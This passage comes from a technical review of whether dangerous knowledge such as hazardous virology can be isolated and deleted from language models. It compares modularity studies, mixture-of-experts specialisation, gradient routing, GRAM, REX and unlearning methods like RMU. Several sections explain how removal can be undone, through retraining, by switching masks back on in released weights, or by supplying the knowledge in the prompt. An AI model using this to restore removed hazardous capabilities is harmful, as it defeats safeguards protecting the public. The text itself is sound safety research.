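where z is the activity of a unit, w is a weight into or out of the units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on weights. They proved that in the best such network each unit carries only one variable if the extreme values of the variables occur in every combination. The variables can be correlated, as long as none of these combinations is missing.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, both have an average of 0 and range from −1 to 1. A mixed unit could carry their sum, but it needs a constant b to keep its activity from going negative:

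z = s₁ + s₂ + b

Its average squared activity is the variance of s₁ plus the variance of s₂ plus b². For two separate units, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, the total is the same two variances plus 1² + 1², so the comparison depends only on the constants.

| Data | b for the mixed unit | b² | Squared constants of the separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners occur | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Corner (−1, −1) is missing and the sum never falls below −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

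If both variables can be −1 at the same time, the mixed unit needs a constant of 2 and uses more energy than the separate units. If that corner of the data is missing, a constant of 1 is enough and the mixed unit uses less energy. Eight data points illustrate the second case: (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) twice each, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) once each. The mixed unit then has an average squared activity of 2.5, compared with 3.5 for the separate pair. (A single mixed unit can't convey both variables, so this comparison assumes that other units in the network supply the rest.) Removing only the tip of the corner doesn't give the mixed unit an advantage, because mixing saves energy only when the square of the constant is below 2.

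Dorrell and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. In one task, an image contained a single lit pixel, and the network had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. The network used separate units for the two answers when activity and weights were penalized and the units could not go negative. Removing corner combinations from the data made single units encode both answers, but removing those on the diagonal did not. Without the penalties and the restriction on the units, the network did not separate the answers even when every combination occurred in the data.

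Language models meet few of these conditions. They are usually trained with weight decay, which matches the penalty on weights. Some use units that can't go negative, but many recent models use gated units, which can. Standard pretraining has no penalty on activity, which is the only source of the advantage of separate units in the theorem. The theorem therefore can't explain what Han and colleagues found, though it suggests that developers could add a penalty on activity to training.

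The theorem would need careful interpretation even in a network that met its conditions. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 passages contain biology and 5 of those contain hazardous virology. Hazardous virology never occurs without biology, so one of the four possible combinations is missing and the theorem predicts mixing. One unit for biology and one for hazardous virology would be active 45 times in total. A unit for harmless biology and a unit for hazardous virology would convey the same information but be active only 40 times. The unit for harmless biology counts as mixed because it depends on both variables, yet this pair would work rather well for recognising hazardous passages. It would not help much with removal, because the network must also store the knowledge that both kinds of passage share.

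### Overlap before any training

Two tasks can share neurons before a model has learned anything. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, from scratch and applied attribution patching at every training step. Before the first step, when all the weights were random, two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons. Two random sets of neurons would share 1%, but Li and Li used a stricter baseline of 4.2%, the average overlap between related pairs of tasks after one step. The initial overlap was about 3.6 times this baseline.

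The two tasks were nearly identical. Both required the model to match a word such as "this" or "these" to a singular or plural noun, with regular nouns in one task and irregular nouns in the other. In both, the prompts in each pair differ in the last word before the answer, and a random network probably reacts to that difference in much the same way in either task. A third version puts an adjective before the noun, so the last word is the same in both prompts. Its overlap with the other two was below the baseline. Li and Li leave the cause open, partly because inserting a random word instead of an adjective did not have the same effect.

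Training then raised the overlap between the first two tasks in abrupt jumps. The largest came at step 80, after about 170 million tokens, and took the overlap above 50%. A second training run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. Li and Li did not find what triggered the jumps.

They argue that modularity can't originate from avoiding interference, because the pattern exists before learning. Their evidence is too narrow for that conclusion. They used 14 tasks, but the main results come from the three agreement tasks, and the model did not learn the physical or social tasks. Overlap between two versions of a grammar task is weak evidence about why language separates from physics. Apart from one brief burst, overlap in the unlearned physical tasks was no higher within the domain than across domains, which fits Han and colleagues' result for GPT-2.

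The study is still good reason for caution about overlap figures. An untrained copy of one of the large models would be a better control than GPT-2, because it would show how much overlap comes from similar prompts alone. This doubt applies less to the ablation results, since an untrained model has no accuracy to lose.

### Measures that disagree

Béna and Goodman had a similar problem with random networks. To test whether each half of their digit-reading network had specialised in its own digit, they considered retraining only the connections from one half to the output. But even a half with random internal weights could then name either digit very well, because its activity still contained most of the original image and the retrained connections did the recognition. They solved this by forcing the output through a bottleneck of five units, which could hold the identity of a digit but not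 much of the image.

For their second measure, they found the 5% of weights that were best at recognising a given digit and counted how many were in each half. For the third, they changed one digit and checked whether the activity of the other half stayed the same. All three measures showed that the halves specialise strongly only when they are almost completely disconnected. Nobody has shown that ordinary language models contain structural divisions nearly that extreme. Han and colleagues' functional groups probably exist within densely connected layers, where little would prevent neighbouring neurons from taking over a deleted function during retraining.

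The evidence that training makes weights cluster is also fragile. In earlier experiments, trained networks were somewhat more clustered than versions with shuffled weights. Daniel Filan, who worked on such experiments, reportedly reran them with a different measure of modularity and found no more clustering than expected by chance.

Measures of function also disagree. Lange and colleagues got different groups when they sorted units by their response to inputs than when they sorted them by their effect on the output. Attribution patching combines both measures, since the change in activity measures a neuron's response and the gradient measures its effect. That makes it a sensible choice for a developer, but its groups may not match those from a method that uses only activity.

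### Whether experts specialise by subject

Many recent language models are already partly built from separate components. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. This design is mainly meant to save computation. But if varied text were enough to create separable parts, one might expect some experts to handle biology and others law, and a developer could then remove a subject by deleting its experts.

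In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found little sign of this in an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, which they trained on a trillion tokens. When they grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. They then kept only the experts that the router used most for a subject. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy on questions in that subject by about 10 points, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 15.

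In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that three models used mostly the same experts for nine broad subjects. The overlap between the most-used experts for different subjects averaged about 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. In the layers they describe in detail, two to five experts received up to 70% of the router's total weight. When they disabled these experts in a single layer of one model, its accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, but they did not compare this with disabling other experts.

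These measured overlaps are probably too high. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each prompt, and in a multiple-choice question that token may well be the same whatever the subject. They also found that the router sent specialist terms, such as chemical symbols, to a wider range of less-used experts.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains the experts' behaviour differently. The router multiplies a token's internal representation by a matrix to get a score for each expert, so tokens with similar representations go to similar sets of experts. In the first layer, for instance, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code. The overlap was smaller in later layers, where context has more influence. On this account, experts have no specialisation of their own,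 and their division of labour follows from how the whole network represents text. That division can be hard to interpret. In some deep layers, unrelated prompts activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading, but the choice of experts diverged once it began to write.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) falls between the two camps. It describes experts as specialists in narrow operations that often belong to one domain, such as handling patent and legal citations. Deleting such an expert would not remove a subject from the model.

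The most recent evidence explains much of the disagreement. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the individual neurons inside experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

importance = √( Σ (p × a)² ) × ‖w‖

Here p is the weight the router gives the expert for a token, a is the neuron's activity, and ‖w‖ is the size of its outgoing weights. The sum runs over all tokens in a sample of text. For each of six models, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for subjects including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different subjects. Disabling a subject's top neurons confirmed that the models relied on them.

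Between 13% and 23% of experts held an unusually large share of a subject's neurons, and together they contained 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for that subject alone. But these experts also contained neurons for other subjects, so ordinary experts specialize only partly, and deleting one removes neurons for several subjects. Multiple-choice questions and longer passages on the same kind of content shared only about 35% of their neurons, which strengthens the suspicion that question format affected Wang, Xu and colleagues' results.

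So varied text seems to produce specialised neurons, but it doesn't gather them into parts that a developer can take out. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that a small change to training partly achieves this. In their second model, EMO, the router first averages its scores for the experts over a whole document and picks a pool of experts, whose size varies at random. Every token in the document must then use experts from that pool. The procedure needs no subject labels, only the boundaries between documents. The experts formed groups for topics such as health and US politics. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered the score on the relevant subject by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The full model was about as good as the ordinary one on general knowledge, though slightly worse on some other tests.

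The EMO paper suggests that a developer could switch off the model's biomedical experts where misuse is a concern. However, its experiments kept the experts for a subject and discarded the others, which shows that the kept experts are enough for that subject. Removal works only if the model can't manage the subject without them. This is far from guaranteed, because one expert in each layer processes every token and all subjects share the layers that combine information across tokens.

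Parts of a network can specialise without being able to work independently. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided layers of a small network into modules and trained it to use one module strongly on each image while using all of them equally often overall. The modules specialised in categories such as dogs or vehicles, although the method never used labels to assign images to modules. They specialised even when every module stayed active during training, but then they depended on one another and did not work well alone. They could be used independently only when training switched off all but the most active module for each image.

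### A narrow capability inside a broad domain

All these studies divide tasks much more coarsely than a developer would need to. In Han and colleagues' physical tasks, a model judges whether a rubber duck floats and whether a glass lampshade breaks, and none of their 46 tasks tests knowledge of biology. Zhou and colleagues have a single category for medicine. Wang, Xu and colleagues put virology in the same category as anatomy, nutrition and ageing. Even a perfect separation at this level would let a developer delete medicine only as a whole.

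Interference also gives little reason to expect finer divisions to form by themselves. A better model of cell membranes makes it easier to predict both a passage about how a dangerous virus enters a cell and one about how a vaccine prevents it. The two passages' gradients probably point in similar directions for the weights that hold this knowledge, so training on one passage helps with the other. Separation would be useful only where the two kinds of text require different continuations from similar contexts, which may involve only a small part of what the model knows about either.

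The overlap figures give some reason for optimism. Even tasks in the same domain shared only about a quarter of their most important neurons, so hazardous virology might have some neurons that ordinary biology hardly uses. But the shared neurons seem to matter a great deal, given the 32-point fall within formal reasoning, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens when only the unshared neurons are disabled. A developer could try this on one of the same models, using pairs of prompts that test hazardous and ordinary virology and setting to zero only the neurons that the ordinary questions don't need. If the model could still answer the hazardous questions, just as most formal reasoning ability remained when Han and colleagues set its neurons to zero, varied training would not have separated the capability well enough to remove it.

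## The view that separation must be built in during training

None of the pressures considered so far reliably separates hazardous virology from the biology around it, but a developer can separate them directly by choosing which weights may learn from which text. This approach doesn't require a theory of why networks become modular, but somebody has to label the text, and most versions require control over pretraining.

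### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues set out the general technique, gradient routing, in 2024. Training works out the gradient backwards, from the loss towards the input, and the derivative at each unit is a sum of contributions from the units it feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α that depends on the training example:

routed derivative at v = Σ α × (routed derivative at u) × (rate of change of u with v)

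The sum runs over the units u that unit v feeds. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks a route, so the example can't change weights it could reach only by that route. The model still uses the whole network to make its prediction, and the blocking affects only what it learns from the result.

One early test used a small network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. During training, digits 0 to 4 could shape only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. An L1 penalty on the numbers encouraged the halves to specialise. To check the split, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder given only the half for 5 to 9 produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is notable because a network that has seen only one group of digits normally produces codes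 that work quite well for the other group too.

They then tried a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. For 20 chosen tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", the update went to 80 particular neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by even more, 1.94. A short round of retraining on web text repaired most of this damage. After further retraining on two passages of hazardous biology, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text, but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation barely changed the 0.18 figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But two passages make a very weak relearning test, and the method is hard to recommend because deleting the neurons initially damages the whole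 model.

### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a version that does much less general damage. They reserve a small part of every layer for the capability to be removed. In their main experiment, this was 64 of the 4,096 hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The reserved weights are the forget parameters, and the rest are the retain parameters. They divide the training text into three classes and apply a different rule to each.

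| Training text | Parts active in the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as belonging to the forget set | Whole network | Forget parameters only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |
| Confidently labelled as belonging to the retain set | Forget parameters set to zero | Retain parameters only |

When training ends, the developer permanently sets the forget parameters to zero. The rule for retain text has already trained the model to work without them, so removing them should disrupt it less than the deletion did in the 2024 experiment.

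Selective gradient masking also applies the mask at a different point. It computes the whole gradient as usual and then discards the entries for the retain parameters. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked the derivative at a unit, which changes the gradient for everything earlier in the network and doesn't stop the example from changing the weights that lead out of that unit. Their 2024 version was much less compute-efficient. When Shilov and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia, it finished training with losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through.

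Their own Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters. They put all articles labelled as biology in the forget class. They put 10% of the rest in the retain class and left 90% unlabelled, so plenty of biology remained in unlabelled articles on medicine and the environment. They compared the result with models trained without biology, or without both biology and the neighbouring sciences. The figures below are compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less training, and the aim is a high penalty for biology.

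| Knowledge | Selective masking | Biology filtered out | Neighbouring sciences filtered out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5–6% | −10% | −15% |

The paper gives the penalty on general knowledge as 6% in one place and 5% in another. The filtered models have negative penalties because they trained on other articles in the time that filtering freed. Selective masking removed the most biology, but it harmed knowledge of medicine and the other neighbouring sciences more than five times as much as filtering out biology alone. A developer who mainly wants to protect medical knowledge might reasonably prefer the simple filter.

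In the relearning test described earlier, the masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as the model trained with the stricter filter and seven times as many as the RMU model. The masked model was slightly worse in general, so it might have been slow to learn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at a similar level of general knowledge. It still needed about as much retraining as the model without biology articles. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

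A complete version for authorised researchers is harder to produce. With the forget parameters in place, the penalty on biology was 85%, so even the full model did poorly in the subject. This is to be expected when a whole science must fit into 64 units and one attention head per layer. Enlarging the reserved part and letting biology text update some of the shared weights cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, but also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

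### Core and auxiliary modules

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, deals with this problem and allows for several capabilities at once. Roland and colleagues published it in July 2026. Each layer contains a large core module and one smaller auxiliary module for each restricted domain. If h is the input to the layer, the output is

E₁(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h)

where E₁ is the core module, Eᵢ is the auxiliary module for domain i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router: labels control the modules during training, and the developer controls them afterwards.

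Two probabilities determine how strictly the domains stay apart. On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active, but the module always learns while the core learns with probability p_as. On ordinary text, the core always learns, and with probability p_cr one auxiliary module, chosen at random, is also active and learns. The main experiment used four auxiliary modules, with p_as set to 0.5 and p_cr to 0.2. The core therefore learned from about half of the virology batches, and the virology module learned from about 5% of the ordinary ones.

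The core is allowed to learn from half of the virology because the full model is weaker otherwise. The auxiliary module would have to learn everything in the text by itself. Letting ordinary text reach the modules is meant to keep the core working properly whichever modules are on. When Roland and colleagues set p_cr to 1 in a small test, the core came to depend on the auxiliary modules and got much worse without them.

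### How to read a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They record how an ordinary model's loss on a domain falls during training and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Reading the curve backwards converts any loss into the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach it. The compute ratio divides that number by the corresponding number for the fully trained ordinary model.

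Suppose A is 10, s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 10 × 10,000^−0.1, or about 3.98. If a model with its virology module off has a loss of 4.19 on virology, the ordinary model reached that loss at about step 6,000, so the compute ratio is 0.6.

In this example, a loss only 5% higher corresponds to 40% less training, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has lost 40% of its virology knowledge or would answer 60% of exam questions correctly. Even perfect removal shouldn't produce a ratio of 0, because much of any virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which a model can learn to predict without training on virology. The benchmark is again a model that was never trained on the domain.

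The most complete results come from a test on synthetic children's stories. Four story topics, such as alien encounters, stood in for the restricted capabilities. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
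| Filtering, one model per combination | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is very close to filtering in every column, while retraining undid nearly everything MaxEnt had achieved.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The core text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. The four restricted domains were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens. Without general papers in the core, a model might do badly on virology papers merely because it had never seen a scientific paper.

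GRAM's performance was again close to that of filtering on the core text, on the domains kept and on the domains removed. Filtering needed five training runs, one on the core text alone and four that each added one domain, whereas GRAM needed one run with the same compute as an ordinary model. GRAM's four modules also allow 16 combinations, and it performed about as well on virology with all the modules on as with only the virology module on.

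A simpler method did nearly as well. It trains the core without any restricted text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each domain. With complete labels, this matched GRAM and filtering at 800 million parameters, but it did worse when several adapters were on together. So a developer with good labels and no need to combine domains may not need gradient routing, as long as the restricted text stays out of the core from the start.

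Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared versions that kept only the core and virology. GRAM and filtering gave similar results at every size. With both methods, performance on the removed domains fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased, while performance on the core stayed close to it. They suggest that small models improve on a specialist domain mostly by learning general language, while large models also learn the specialist content, which a model trained without that text can't learn elsewhere.

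This is the best evidence that built-in separation might work in large models, but part of the apparent gain in resistance to relearning comes from the test getting easier as models grew. The test always used about half a million tokens per removed domain, while the training data grew with the model. That sample was equivalent to about 22% of a domain's training text at the smallest size and 0.2% at the largest. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

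The 5-billion-parameter result for virology is also out of line with the others. In the smaller runs, gradients from ordinary text leaked into the auxiliary modules' updates, and Roland and colleagues made up for the resulting weakness by showing the models restricted text three or four times as often. They fixed the leak at 5 billion parameters but kept the extra text, and the model became better at virology than they intended. A dotted line on their graph shows the value they would otherwise expect. This affects the comparison of retained virology more than that of removal. In a check at 200 million parameters, fixing the leak raised the ratio for retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio for removed domains at about 0.7.

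### When labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appears when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training text for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as ordinary, so the filtered model trained on half of the restricted text. GRAM trained on the same unlabelled text with every module active and learning. After all four auxiliary modules were removed, its compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Its ratio on core text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. GRAM's standard design did not perform well in this setting, so the researchers had to make the auxiliary modules much smaller.

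Cloud and colleagues propose absorption as the explanation. They suggest that the module first learns features from labelled examples that are useful for the whole domain. Those features then help the model predict unlabelled text from the same domain. This leaves less error to correct, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

A network with two weights shows how this could work. Let r be a weight in the core and f a weight in the removable module, and suppose that predicting a hazardous passage perfectly requires r + f = 1. The loss is ½(1 − r − f)², and both weights start at 0. A labelled passage changes only f, and an unlabelled one changes both by the same amount. If half of the passages have labels, f changes twice as much as r, so training ends with f at ⅔ and r at ⅓. Deleting f leaves a third of the knowledge. Filtering out the labelled passages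 before training would leave all of it, because the unlabelled passages would still raise r to 1.

If the labelled passages come first, f reaches 1 before r starts to grow, and the unlabelled passages then leave r unchanged. Other text can have a similar effect more slowly. Suppose the rest of the training data pulls r gently towards 0 because this fact doesn't help predict it. Whenever r shrinks, f grows to make up the difference, until f is 1 and r is 0. But if r also helps predict ordinary biology text, that text pulls r up, and deleting the module won't remove what r holds.

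The example also shows why the module has to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tried an older design, DEMix, with one expert for the forget set and a second for everything else. Only one expert was active on any given passage. Unlabelled forget text went to the second expert, so absorption did not occur.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled knowledge escapes absorption. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage was at most 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher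 in smaller models.

Evidence that absorption is the mechanism is more mixed. When Shilov and colleagues turned off all the masks, Spanish text updated the forget parameters much more strongly than English text did, as absorption predicts. But both languages updated the retain parameters with similar strength. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with such low leakage, and suggest that the direction of the updates may matter more than their size.

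The finding that routing loses less than filtering when labels are missing is fairly well established in small models. Three studies support it, although they share some authors. The explanation is less certain, and Roland and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. In both the Spanish test and the half-labelled test, labels were missing at random. A real classifier tends to miss passages that don't look like the rest, and those may be the ones a module is worst at absorbing. The Wikipedia experiment is more reassuring, since its labels came from a real classifier with natural errors.

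### Whether biology has anything similar

Under the product rule, strong connections change more than weak ones, so an early lead tends to persist. An early lead also tends to persist in absorption, but for a different reason. A module absorbs new examples because it has already removed the error that would have trained the other parts, whatever the strength of its connections. Sandbrink and colleagues' gated network is a closer match to absorption, because a path that suited one task slightly better came to specialise in it.

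The pull on r in the two-weight example also resembles the selection against interference in Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks, but none of the biological proposals has an equivalent of the label. Natural selection can favour a genome in which two functions are separate, but it can't specify that one set of genes may adapt to winter and another to summer. In the biological accounts, boundaries form where the tasks differ. A developer with labels can try to draw a boundary within the subject of biology, where differences between tasks would probably not produce one.

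### A separate mask for every source

Training labels can identify only a document's source, without marking whether its text is hazardous. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons, which were active on every article, and 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title seeded a random number generator that chose which 100 sinks were active for that article.

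Two articles have only about one sink in common on average, but each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Unlike GRAM, this design lets every article update the shared neurons freely. Ghosal and colleagues argue that facts found in only one article end up in the sinks anyway. A sink receives far fewer conflicting updates than the shared neurons, which get them from millions of other articles, so the sink learns such a fact first. The shared neurons then have little left to learn, and whatever they did learn fades. This is the same process as the gentle pull on r. As expected under this explanation, giving articles more sinks in common slightly increased leakage into the shared neurons.

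To make the model forget an article, the researchers replaced that article's sinks with those of the most similar article when running the model. The model mostly lost facts found only in the forgotten article but kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model never trained on the article. Another experiment treated all seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source off, the model relearned the books no faster than a model never trained on them, whereas retraining reversed a standard unlearning method within 10 steps. General performance matched that of an ordinary model of the same size.

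This works very well for removing a particular book or article, but less well for removing a dangerous capability. If ten papers describe the same hazardous technique and each has its own sinks, the technique will tend to be stored in the shared neurons because the papers have it in common. The developer would have to treat all hazardous papers as one source, which again requires hazard labels.

Publishing the weights is also a problem, because anyone who knows how the masks work can then switch a source back on unless the developer sets its sinks to zero. Doing that for one hazardous source would be fine, but with article-sized sources, 55 such deletions would destroy about half of the pool.

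### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Every method so far has to start before the model learns the hazardous material. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues introduced REX, which tries to create the separation afterwards. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose experts a developer can add or delete.

REX first finds the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies eight of them in each layer as new experts and weakens the originals. In the training that follows, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the new ones unavailable. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep other tokens away from them. Because the original experts no longer receive hazardous text, they should gradually lose their hazardous knowledge through catastrophic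 forgetting. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. Guessing scores 25.

| Version | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9 | 78.6 |
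| Clean-up alone, on the original model | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| New experts put back for fine-tuning, then deleted | 42.8 | 78.7 |

Deleting the new experts removed something specific to them. In another model, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score on hazardous biology almost unchanged. But in Qwen3.5, deletion alone still left a score of 62.9, so most of the knowledge was not confined to the new experts. The clean-up lowered the score more, but when it was used alone, ordinary fine-tuning brought the score back to 78.8.

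The most impressive figure is the 42.8 in the last row, but it depends on who does the fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model, and then deleted those experts again, which removed much of what the model had relearned. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The row above is a better guide to what happens when that person fine-tunes the model. There, ordinary fine-tuning restored about two-thirds of the original margin above guessing, even though the fine-tuning data left out the life sciences. An attacker who retrained on hazardous text would presumably recover more.

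General knowledge scores fell by about five points before fine-tuning, and most of the loss was in biology and health. A model called Intern-S2 scored 68.2 on those subjects after deletion and clean-up, compared with 85.8 after clean-up alone. Scores on all other subjects differed by one point. REX seems to have moved a lot of ordinary biology into the new experts along with the hazardous part.

### What each method needs

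| Method | Labels | Compute | Starts before pretraining? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues | A list of tokens, or labels on some documents | About five times as much in the Wikipedia comparison | Yes | 0.7 billion parameters |
| Selective masking, Shilov and colleagues | Forget labels, plus some reliable retain labels | 5–6% more for the same general knowledge | Yes | 254 million |
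| GRAM, Roland and colleagues | A domain for each text, though half can be missing | Same as one ordinary run | Yes | 5 billion |
| Sparse masks, Ghosal and colleagues | The source of every document | About the same as an ordinary model | Yes | 1 billion |
| REX, Jin and colleagues | A hazardous and a general collection of text | Further training of a finished model | No | 35 billion |

A company that is about to train a new model and has imperfect labels would probably do best with GRAM. A company that already has a mixture-of-experts model can use only REX, and would get weaker removal. The four methods that start before pretraining have been tested only on models far smaller than the leading ones, and Roland and colleagues warn that adding GRAM to a production system would take considerable engineering work. The amount of restricted text may also matter. Biology made up almost 4% of the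 Wikipedia data, and Shilov and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to be rarer.

The effect of later training on the separation is largely unknown. Developers normally fine-tune a model to follow instructions and behave well before they release it. Roland and colleagues say this could strengthen or erode the separation, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the question to future work. Of the five, only REX includes a direct test, and its result depended on having the removable experts present throughout. In addition, most of the experiments measured loss on text, which is only an indirect guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

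No change to the weights can stop an attacker from putting hazardous knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model could use that knowledge even if training had completely removed it from the weights. A capable model that understands general biology might need only a few pages of material.

Overlap between capabilities is the hardest problem. Cloud and colleagues say that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge, and Roland and colleagues add that clean separation may then be impossible by any method. If developers label a passage about how viruses enter cells for the core, the knowledge remains available to a weapon maker, but if they label it for the removable module, deleting the module also takes the knowledge away from a vaccine researcher.

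## Can a capability be removed once a model has learned it?

If training on varied text is enough to separate a model's functions, hazardous knowledge already has its own part of the finished model, and deleting that part should remove it. If developers have to build the separation in, ordinary training has mixed the knowledge into weights the model also uses for other subjects. Deleting it afterwards should then either leave much of it behind or damage the model's knowledge of those subjects. Post-hoc unlearning is a fair test of these predictions because it starts from a model that nobody prepared for the removal.

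### What RMU and MaxEnt change

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, along with the multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity that most of these studies use. RMU acts on the model's internal activity at a chosen layer. It minimises

loss = average of |h − cu|² on the forget set + α × average of |h − h₀|² on the retain set

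Here h is the layer's activity after a token, h₀ is what the original model's activity would have been, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activity along u, and α sets the weight of the second term. On hazardous text, the first term replaces the layer's activity with the same meaningless pattern every time. The second term keeps the activity on other text as it was. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the disturbance as limited to a small window of layers. When Jin and colleagues used RMU as a clean-up step, they let it change weights in only a few early layers. The later layers then receive noise in place of hazardous text and can't produce the answer, but any facts stored in their weights remain.

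MaxEnt, short for maximising entropy, acts on the outputs instead. It trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the forget set, while an ordinary prediction loss preserves its performance on the retain set. The forget-set loss depends only on these probabilities, so any change that flattens them lowers the loss, including a change near the output that leaves the stored facts intact.

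A simple example shows why training tends to produce that kind of change. Suppose a network stores 1,000 facts, each in its own weight k, and their signals all pass through one shared weight g. The strength of each answer is g × k, and all the weights start at 1. To suppress the answers, gradient descent can shrink g or shrink every k. The gradient for g adds up the contributions of all 1,000 facts, so it starts 1,000 times as large as the gradient for any single k. With very small steps, g falls to 0 while each k falls only to 0.9995, so the network stops giving the answers even though the weights that store the facts have barely changed.

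If someone then retrains this network on just 10 of the facts, g rises again, and the other 990 answers return to about 96% of their original strength even though the retraining didn't include them.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains a model on some of the unlearned facts and then asks about others, detects exactly this kind of recovery. They divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth. Their measure was

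recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The figure of at least 88% in the first section is this recovery rate. It covers RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 64% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 39%, which is still far below 88%.

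Deeb and Roger tested whether these methods failed because they had to spare the model's other abilities. They applied RMU at increasing strength to the dates of twentieth-century events. Even when accuracy on the material to be kept had fallen to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates, so damaging the model's other abilities had not removed the facts either.

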